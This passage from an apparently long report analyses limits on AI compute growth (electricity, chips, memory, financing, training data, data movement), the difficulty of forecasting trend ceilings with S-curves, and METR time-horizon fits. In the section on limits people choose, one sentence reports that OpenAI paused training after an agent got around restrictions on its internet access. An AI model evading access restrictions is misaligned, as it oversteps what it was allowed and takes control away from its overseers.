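| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Data movement | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Network delays of 2024 hardware |

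It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Training runs have kept up with the trend so far. Nesov's estimate for the largest run of 2026 is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, above the 8 × 10²⁶ that fourfold growth from 2024 would give.

### Electricity

The power a training run needs grows more slowly than its computation. Meta used about 27 megawatts to train Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of 2024. Epoch AI expected a run 5,000 times larger in 2030 to need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, because chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would halve the energy per operation, and the run would last three times as long.

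Sites of that size may exist sooner than the study assumed. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre in New Carlisle has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, the largest site will reach 5 gigawatts in 2028.

The national forecast also looks too low. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts of power by 2030, but AI data centres worldwide already had about that much at the end of 2025. Computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year and chips are becoming 40% more efficient each year, so power use should grow about 1.8-fold a year. If half of the 2025 total was in the United States, the country would pass 30 gigawatts in early 2027.

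Expanding the grid takes longer than building data centres or power plants. Builders can finish a large data centre, a gas plant or a solar farm in under two years, but a transmission line takes about ten, and new power plants in the United States have recently waited about five years for a grid connection. Companies can avoid some of that delay by generating power on site. They can afford to, because the 2024 study estimated that powering AI chips in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the chips themselves.

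The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts a year without a crisis, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views. As a precedent, the country added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010. Power shortages may still delay some sites, but they no longer look like the first limit on the whole industry.

### Chips and memory

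Analysts count AI chips in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at more than 15 million. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million. If one company can get at most a fifth of the world's chips, as the 2024 study supposed, the total would have to reach about 100 million before any company could do that run. At 2.5-fold growth a year, it would get there around the start of 2028.

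Growth at that rate depends on AI taking factory capacity away from other products. The H100s planned for 2024 required only about 5% of the relevant chipmaking capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI expected TSMC's total advanced capacity to grow by just 5% to 20% a year, and each new AI chip to be 44% faster than the previous year's. For computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips would have to rise by about 74% a year. By a rough calculation, AI chips would use all of TSMC's advanced capacity between 2030 and 2032, or sooner if newer chips use more silicon. Growth in computing power would then fall to between 1.5-fold and 1.7-fold a year.

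TSMC is trying to expand faster than that. In January 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity that year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, and its customers were still asking for more.

Memory is already scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Manufacturers increased production partly by converting lines that had made ordinary computer memory. This probably helps explain why the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, as Alderson reports on a personal blog in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*. Alderson expects shortages to get worse through 2027 and ease when new factories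 open in 2028. Patel is less optimistic and expects memory and processor chips to limit AI by 2030.

The same chips also have to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's newest NVIDIA chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on how much text each request includes. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and appeared to be growing tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold. If every request were short and demand were at the top of its range, demand would overtake supply by mid-2027. For the long requests that AI agents make, demand may already exceed supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

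The leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the chip supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, from a quarter in 2025 to all of it in 2027. Growth in their compute will therefore have to slow fairly soon, even if chip production keeps growing at the same rate.

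### Money

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Then they could keep increasing investment only by borrowing, raising money from investors or using their savings.

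To see how long money could support fivefold growth, suppose a company builds a site each year with five times the computing power of the last. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion. In the 2024 study, the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, or rises about 1.4-fold a year, so each new site would cost about 3.5 times as much as the last. The cost would be $123 billion after one year, $429 billion after two and $1.5 trillion after three.

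| Money available for one site | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the four companies' 2026 plans | 1.3 |
| All of their 2026 plans | 2.4 |
| A quarter, if spending keeps rising 77% a year | 2.4 |
| All of it, if spending keeps rising 77% a year | 4.4 |

The last row isn't realistic, because the four companies would be spending $7 trillion a year by the fourth year and putting nearly all of it into one site. A quarter is close to the share that Epoch AI thought the best-supplied company could devote to a single run. On that assumption, fivefold growth would end between late 2027 and early 2029.

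Compute would keep growing after that, but more slowly. If spending rose 77% a year and each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, total computing power would grow about 2.5-fold a year, as it has been. Even that rate would be hard to sustain. Investment in computing infrastructure had already reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

People in the industry disagree about whether money is already the main constraint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In an article introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out computing power, The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity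 can cost as much as $50 billion. Both views could be right, because a leading developer with fast-growing sales can raise money more easily than a smaller company that has to build before finding customers.

### Training data

Developers usually increase the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from together. Under a common rule, called Chinchilla scaling, a model should learn from 20 tokens for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is:

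training FLOP = 0.3·D²

Epoch AI estimated that the public web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Compute rises with the square of the data, so a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 66 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of text needed grows by a factor of only about 2.2. Text from the web would then last about two and a half years, until early 2029.

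Other forecasts give similar dates. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) forecast that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Chan and colleagues say internet data are growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028.

After that, developers can continue by training on the same text more than once. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a developer throws away the worst 80% of the data and trains on the rest ten times, which doubles the effective supply. Adding images and video might triple it.

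Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Epoch AI roughly estimated that generating the data would take as much computation as training on them, so a run would need twice as much in total. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is a delay of only about five months. Synthetic data work best when a computer can check the answers, as it can for code and mathematics. Models can get worse if they learn from too much unchecked synthetic text. Chan and colleagues also point out that biology may require slow, expensive experiments, whereas AI agents can test changes to AI software quickly. A shortage of human text may therefore slow progress a lot in some subjects but very little in AI research.

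### Moving data through large clusters

A training run takes at least as long as its longest chain of steps that have to happen in order. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. Developers train the model on many pieces of text at once, called a batch, but it has to finish one batch before it can learn from the next. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond some size, increasing them further reduces it very little.

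Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 700 trillion parameters on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, which takes about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. With 60 million tokens per batch, there are about 230 million batches. To finish in nine months, the computers can spend only a tenth of a second on each one. If every layer adds at least 120 microseconds of delay, the model can have about 850 layers. That is roughly the number Epoch AI's assumptions imply for a model of that size, so adding more chips wouldn't make the run faster.

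If training compute grew fivefold a year from 2026, it would reach the low end of this limit, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, around 2031. Efficiency could suffer sooner, because training would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. Above that size, chips would spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI paper.

Hardware makers are already working on the problem. In its 2024 calculation, Epoch AI assumed groups of eight closely connected chips and suggested larger groups as one solution. NVIDIA's newer systems connect 72. Spreading a training run across the country to find enough power would add little delay, because a signal could go twice around an 11,000-kilometre ring of fibre in 110 milliseconds. With that delay for each batch, a 300-day run could still process 240 million batches.

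### Dettmers, Fu and Ord on what comes next

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers says he believes hardware is close enough to its limits to end rapid progress. He starts with the movement of data inside a computer. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic take few resources, but data still have to travel to the part of the chip that does it, and he says the resources needed to move them rise with the square of the distance. A manufacturer could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic capacity than its memory could supply with data.

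He argues that AI chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and later gains came from improvements that manufacturers can make only once, such as lower precision and faster memory. He expects better connections between chips to stop helping much in 2026 or 2027.

The rest of his argument is economic. Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. While chips were improving exponentially, companies could get those resources at a roughly steady cost, but now the cost has to grow exponentially. In December 2025, he predicted that scaling would last one or perhaps two more years.

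Some of the later evidence supports him. NVIDIA's GB300 system does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than the GB200, according to figures in Epoch AI's analysis, but it can't move data in and out of memory any faster. The shortage of memory also fits his account. But the supply of new computing power was still growing quickly in late 2026, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowdown in that growth since 2024.

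Dettmers also points out that small companies such as Moonshot AI reach the frontier with far fewer resources. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag between open models, including those from such companies, and the best closed ones at about four months. Dettmers argues from the small companies' success that expensive hardware may turn into a liability. But if they can get that close with much less hardware, better software could also keep AI improving after hardware growth slows. His claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will never happen depends partly on his definition, which includes physical work by robots.

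Dan Fu, a computer scientist at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* summarizes his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' maximum speed, and that systems answering users often use less than 10%. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast with Dettmers, he added that current models lag behind the newest hardware. NVIDIA's sales are consistent with this, since the company had not yet recorded revenue from its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

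Part of that unused capacity isn't really available, for the reason Dettmers gives. When a model writes an answer, its chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory while their arithmetic units sit idle. Engineers can fill some of the idle time by starting on other users' requests, or by having a small model guess several words ahead for the large model to check. The second method alone raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI reports that over one recent year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This is fairly strong evidence for Fu's view.

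The gains Fu describes can happen only once, however. Raising the share of capacity that training uses from 20% to 40% would double the effective compute, which equals about five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. Even raising it to 100% would provide only a year's growth. Fu has a good answer to the claim that progress must stop now, but not to the claim that it will slow within a few years.

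Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. It is too early to check this, and "appreciable" is vague. The limits on money and on the leading companies' share of chips both suggest that growth in training compute will slow at some point between 2027 and 2029, much as *Slowdown After 2028* projects. It is less clear whether progress in AI's abilities would slow as much, because better software could partly make up for slower growth in compute.

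### Limits that people choose

People can also slow AI down before any resource runs out. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It paused training of its most capable models again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Governments could stop approving data centres, which would make power and land scarce no matter how much money companies had. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for growth to leave its current trend, along with shortages of chips or energy. These decisions don't follow a growth curve, so their timing is harder to predict than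 that of a memory shortage.

### What happens when one limit goes away?

Removing a single limit gains little time while growth is this fast. The 2024 study's overall estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and its central estimate for chips alone was 9 × 10²⁹. If electricity became unlimited, training compute growing fivefold a year would rise from the first figure to the second in 11 months. Solving the chip shortage as well would gain another nine months before training reached the low end of the limit on data movement. In practice, money would probably run out first, because someone would still have to pay for more chips and power plants.

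Some companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where solar panels could get almost constant sunlight and operators wouldn't need land or a grid connection. This would make power easier to get, but power is probably not the tightest limit. If power costs 40% as much as the chips, getting it for free would cut the combined bill by at most 29%, and the savings would have to cover the cost of launching everything. The computers would need the same scarce chips and memory as those on the ground, and with no air or water around them, they could get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Patel thinks putting AI chips in space is science fiction for this decade. It would make more sense later, if chips became plentiful but sites with enough power to run them were still scarce.

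## Why is it hard to tell where a growth trend will stop?

A trend that is still climbing steeply contains very little information about where it will level off, so fitting an S-curve to the record of AI progress rarely shows where the ceiling is. The forecasts that growth in training compute will slow between 2027 and 2029 come instead from counting chips, money and power, which is harder than fitting a curve.

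### Two curves with very different ceilings

In the logistic equation, the term 1 − A/M slows growth as the size A approaches the ceiling M. Early on, this term is almost exactly 1 whatever the ceiling is. So two curves that both start at 1, and would grow at the same rate if nothing slowed them, grow at almost the same rate at first even if one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 1,000,000.

| Size with the high ceiling | Size with the low ceiling at the same time | Gap | Growth rate with the low ceiling, as a share of the other |
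|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 9.91 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 91.0 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 50% |

Suppose each measurement has a typical error of 5%. After tenfold growth, the gap between the curves is less than a fifth of that error, which is too small to detect. After hundredfold growth, the gap is a little under twice the typical error, so a single measurement might give a hint of it. The difference becomes obvious only when the lower curve is near its inflection point.

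Even this comparison understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the observer knows the starting size and the growth rate. Forecasters have to estimate both from the same data, and small errors in those estimates can hide the slowdown. An exponential that starts 2% higher and grows 2% more slowly stays within about 2% of the low-ceiling curve up to a size of 91. By a rough calculation, telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 75 evenly spaced measurements over that range, or about 20,000 if the measurements stopped at a size of 10.

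Three exact measurements would determine a true logistic curve, because it has only three unknowns (its starting size, growth rate and ceiling). A simple simulation shows what happens with a little noise. It adds a small random error to each point from a known S-curve and refits the curve whenever a new point arrives. The fitted ceiling is wildly wrong during the early phase and can still be wrong after more than 40 points, when the curve is in its nearly straight middle stretch. The estimate settles down only once the data begin to level off.

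Researchers have run into the same difficulty in biology. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) tested growth models on 22 simulated observations from the first five days. These were enough to estimate the growth rate but not the final size. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) used data that extended into the middle of a logistic curve. This made it possible to estimate the ceiling, but the range of plausible values was extremely wide.

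A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence of where a trend will stop. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) makes this point about epidemic models, whose fitted curves can follow case counts closely while their parameters remain uncertain. One of these models is the growth equation with p between 0 and 1.

Anders Sandberg and colleagues found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that S-curves, or sigmoids, often fit the past impressively but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. When the data stop too early, the fitted inflection point tends to fall close to the present. That puts the ceiling at about twice the current level, because a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling. So a forecast that growth is about to slow and will end at roughly double today's level may only reflect where the data stopped.

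### The cause of the slowdown may be new

The logistic equation assumes that the growth rate falls from the beginning, though only slightly at first. If the slowing term were 1 − (A/M)² instead, a curve at a tenth of its ceiling would have lost 1% of its growth rate rather than 10%. Growth could also stay exponential up to some size and only then begin to slow, in which case even perfect measurements from before the slowdown would give no information about the ceiling.

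The end of a growth trend can be hard to predict when the cause of the slowdown had no effect on the early growth. The first people to buy a new product are often enthusiasts, so it is hard to estimate from their purchases how many other people will ever want one. World population growth slowed because birth rates fell as countries grew richer, so measuring how crowded the Earth was would not have helped predict the slowdown.

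It is better to estimate the ceiling from what drives and limits the growth than from the trend itself. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of an epidemic, which people can forecast if they know how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can catch it. If everyone mixes at random and each early patient infects three others, new infections start to fall once two-thirds of the population is immune. Forecasters can calculate this threshold without a long record of cases.

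For AI, estimates of chip supply, spending and the physical limits of hardware can help indicate where growth will stop. These estimates are uncertain too, but other people can check their assumptions one by one, whereas a ceiling obtained by fitting a curve to past data offers nothing comparable to check.

### Stops that forecasters called too early

One well-documented failure is an estimate of where US population growth would stop. Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. Their formula put the ceiling at 197 million people, 2.1 times the 1910 population, and the inflection point in 1914, four years after their last data point. Sandberg and colleagues warn about almost exactly this pattern.

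For a while the forecast was fairly accurate. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, reported that it had been 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.25% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. They could not tell whether the 1940 error was a temporary fluctuation or the start of a different trend. When they fitted a new curve that included the latest counts, the ceiling fell to 184 million. The table compares both curves with the census figures in *U.S. Population Data*.

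| Year | 1920 curve (millions) | 1940 curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | – |

By 1970 the population had passed both ceilings. The extra data had made the forecast worse, because the slow growth of the 1930s turned out to be temporary. Pearl and colleagues had always said that the curve would hold only if the conditions of growth didn't change substantially. That condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecast much less useful, since nobody can tell from the curve whether conditions will change. A later logistic fit, to the counts up to 2000, has a ceiling of 443 million. It also deserves little trust, because it puts the 1790 population at about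 twice its true size.

Forecasts of solar power have repeatedly been too low. Alexander describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual installations with forecasts from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (the essay calls the agency the "World Energy Organization"). In each edition, the agency expected the amount of new solar power to level off at around the latest figure or even fall, but it kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake with falling birth rates, repeatedly projecting that they were about to flatten out in countries where they then kept dropping.

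Alexander's favourite example is a 2026 forecast that METR's time horizons would level off, though people still dispute how to interpret those data. His list includes only failed forecasts, so we can't use it to estimate how often such forecasts are wrong. But in each case the forecasters expected the change to begin at about the time they were writing, and they had no particular reason to expect it then.

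### Trends that did stop

The official speed record for aircraft rose for decades and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. As Alexander understands it, the rise involved three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each kind of engine until it approached its limits, and then a better kind replaced it. After the last replacement, no government or company wanted faster aircraft enough to pay for developing them. A good engineer might have estimated the top speed of the engines, but predicting the end of the trend also required knowing what people would pay for.

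Chip clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stopped rising quickly around 2005. Until then, each generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, so manufacturers could raise the speed without making the chip much hotter. Once they could no longer reduce the voltage much, faster chips produced too much heat, so the industry's forecast of 10 GHz processors failed.

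However, the number of transistors on a chip kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. Programs that could divide their work among those processors kept getting faster, while others gained much less. A prediction in 2005 that chip progress was about to stall would have been right about clock speed but not transistor counts. AI training divides into parallel work unusually well, so it benefited from the continued growth in transistor counts.

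### How S-curves add up to an exponential

A long exponential trend can consist entirely of technologies that level off. In a simple example, each new technology follows the same S-curve as the one before, but arrives ten years later and has a ceiling ten times as high. Ten years from now, each technology will be where its predecessor is today, but at ten times the size, so their total grows tenfold every decade for as long as new technologies keep arriving.

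Computer chips seem to have developed roughly like this. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) studied how many transistors Intel fitted into a given area between 1959 and 2013. They found six waves of growth, and in each one density rose at least tenfold within about six years, then barely changed for at least three. A tenfold rise in six years is a doubling every 1.8 years. Six such waves over 54 years multiply density at least a millionfold, which averages out to a doubling every 2.7 years or less.

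An engineer who looked only at the latest three years could have concluded several times that progress was over, and would have overestimated the long-run pace during the steep parts. *The real cost of sequencing* likewise explains other long trends in computing, including the growth of hard-drive storage, as several S-curves added together.

A growth trend can continue after one technology reaches its limit. Today's kind of transistor may allow only another 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, but a different kind of hardware could improve beyond that. Similarly, if larger training runs stop helping much, AI developers may find another way to improve their models, as they have before.

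Stacking S-curves can't guarantee that a trend will continue. The next technology has to exist, and someone has to pay for it before it is better than the old one. Aircraft speeds also followed a stack of S-curves, until nobody added another. The past record shows that engineers found replacements in time, which is some evidence that they will again, but the curve doesn't show whether the next technology is ready.

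### Will a trend last as long again?

If we know nothing about why a trend is growing, we might expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander calls this Lindy's Law and applies it to AI. He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, so it has lasted seven years and, by this rule, might last about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

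That figure follows from assuming that we are seeing the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted t years so far and will last T years in total. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than another y years only if T is greater than t + y, which means that the fraction must be below t/(t + y). So:

chance that the trend ends within y years = 1 − t/(t + y)

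With t = 7 and y = 2, this is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% when y equals t, which is where the rule of thumb comes from. Alexander illustrates the formula with geysers. If a geyser last erupted 10 minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of another eruption within the next hour, compared with about one in a billion if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

The rule gives a very wide range. A seven-year-old trend has a 5% chance of ending within four and a half months and a 5% chance of lasting more than another 133 years. The median is another seven years, but the average is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to extremely long trends.

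The answer also depends on when the trend began, which is often subjective. Dating AI's rapid progress from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives 12.5% instead of 22%. If a new trend began in 2024, with models trained to reason at length before answering, the figure is 50%.

The formula also assumes that the trend has no typical lifespan. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a version of the rule, and the physicist Carlton Caves criticised it. The rule would give a 90-year-old a 50% chance of living to 180, because it leaves out what we know about how long people live. For AI, it leaves out the cost of data centres and the supply of chips, which are much better evidence about the next few years than the age of the trend.

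The rule's record on the trends in this report is mixed. In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues had almost 2,000 years of data on accelerating population growth. Under the rule, the acceleration had about a 0.5% chance of ending within ten years, but it did. By 2005, clock speeds had been rising for 34 years, since the first microprocessor. Under the rule, they had an even chance of rising until 2039, but they stopped long before then. Transistor density had been rising for ten years by 1969 and was still rising in 2013, which had a 19% chance under the rule. Three cases can't refute a rule about probabilities, especially when the first two come from a list of trends known to have stopped.

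Still, the two failures suggest a reason for caution. People tend to ask about a trend once it has become large enough to be alarming, and by then it may also be large enough to strain whatever supports it. For example, leading AI companies can't for long keep increasing their compute faster than the world makes chips.

Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof. Anyone who says that AI will stop improving before it reaches some dangerous level should explain either what will stop it or why they reject the default. This is fair, but someone who is certain that the trend will continue also needs a reason, because a 22% chance that it ends within two years is too high to ignore.

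### How soon could anyone see AI progress speeding up?

It is also hard to tell when AI progress has started to accelerate. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements someone would need to see to tell acceleration from a steady pace.

In one model, AI improves in separate steps of equal size. If progress is steady (p = 1), the average wait between steps stays the same. If p is above 1, each step makes the next one arrive sooner. With p = 1.39 and steps of 10%, each average wait is about 3.6% shorter than the last. But the waits are random and vary as much as those between radioactive decays, so a 3.6% change is impossible to see at first.

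The number of steps needed is approximately:

n = (12·z²/d²)^(1/3)

Here d, which measures how much each step speeds up the next, is (p − 1) times the natural logarithm of 1.1, or 0.037. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of being wrong in either direction, z is 1.645. The formula has a cube root because the evidence builds up slowly at first. After k steps the pace differs from a steady one by about k·d, and each wait adds evidence in proportion to the square of that difference. Adding up these squares over n steps gives about d²·n³/3, which has to reach 4z² before the observer can tell the two possibilities apart at that error rate.

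The formula gives 28.6, so 29 steps, by which time capability has grown 16-fold (1.1²⁹ = 15.9). The formula is exact only for very small steps, however. An exact calculation gives 30 steps and a 17-fold gain. Li and colleagues also worked out how long this would take if software efficiency were doubling about every four and a half months at the start:

| Size of each step | Steps needed | Growth in capability by then | Months passed (average) | Months left before the formula reaches infinity (average) |
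|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Progress in small steps gives observers much more warning, because they see more steps before capability has grown very far. If most progress came from a few large jumps, such as major new models, the evidence might not be clear until the acceleration was almost complete.

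Real observers would probably need longer, because the calculation makes the task as easy as possible. It assumes that the observer knows how fast progress was at the start and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, sees every improvement on the day it happens, starting from the first, and makes a single decision at the end. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the starting pace would need about 1.59 times as many steps. For steps of 10%, that means 46 steps and an 80-fold gain. A weaker acceleration would also be harder to detect. With p = 1.1, the formula gives 71 steps, by which time capability would have grown almost 900-fold. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of steps would be enough to rule it out.

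It isn't clear what should count as a step, either. Li and colleagues describe 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of an error. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, so the release could count as 722, 719 or 372 new ideas. Some of the remaining results might also be wrong.

However, real observers can use evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much of the research at AI companies is automated. Like Fermi's neutron counts, these measurements could reveal a strengthening feedback loop before the pace of progress visibly changed.

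Even if we detected the acceleration, its timing would still be uncertain. If progress came in doublings and p were known to be 1.39, the model would reach infinity after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. Uncertainty about r, the returns to research effort, widens the range much further. Li and colleagues used an illustrative range for r that matches the published estimate for computer vision and gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. When r is above 1, the median time to infinity is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The long waits come from values of r only slightly above 1, which are also the hardest to distinguish from steady growth.

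## Has AI progress begun to level off?

Most measures of AI ability were still rising quickly in late 2026. However, one research team fitted an S-curve to the best-known measure and found that its steepest growth had ended in June 2025. Both sides use the same data, and newer models have come out since, so we can check the forecasts against what happened.

### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure time horizons, METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI system attempts the same tasks, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

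P = σ(b·(log H − log t))

P is the chance that the system completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and b measures how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the bracket is zero, so the chance is 50%.

METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth looks like a straight line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that a straight line fitted the data very well and implied that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

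The measured rate of progress depends partly on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. The new set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The human times are uncertain too, since METR had to estimate some of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in these times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects every model in the same way shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the hardest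 tasks were also the most skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

### An S-curve through the same points

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve has its inflection point on June 6, 2025, about five months before the data end.

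That implies a ceiling only twice the curve's level in June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a time horizon of a little over two hours on the older set of tasks, so the curve can't level off much above four and a half hours.

The S-curve came much closer to the data than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimize this error, while METR minimized the error in the logarithm of the horizon. The choice matters because squared errors in minutes give most of the weight to the newest models. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts nine times as much as predicting eight minutes for a model whose horizon is four minutes.

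Their second model explains why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

H = g₁·B·(1 + g₂·R)

B is base ability, which comes from larger models and better data. R is reasoning ability, which comes from training models to reason at length before they answer, as OpenAI began doing with o1 in 2024. The constants g₁ and g₂ set how much each contributes, and R is zero for models without this training. Both abilities follow S-curves, with fitted inflection points of November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning kept the trend going just as base ability began to level off.

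While both abilities grow exponentially, their product grows at the sum of their rates. That growth slows when one ability levels off and stops when both have. The model therefore assumes an eventual plateau unless a new breakthrough adds another factor. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave others to judge whether such a breakthrough is likely.

They also tried a version in which both abilities grow exponentially forever. Its error was 2,875, compared with 204 for the version with S-curves. This gap isn't strong evidence against exponential growth, because the exponential version becomes a single exponential when g₂ is very small, and METR's single exponential had an error of only 340. The high error must therefore come from the fitting method, which aimed to predict success on individual tasks instead of the horizons themselves.

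The second model and METR's trend give similar forecasts until about July 3, 2026. After that, METR's trend keeps rising while the second model levels off. Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was still plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

### The models that came next

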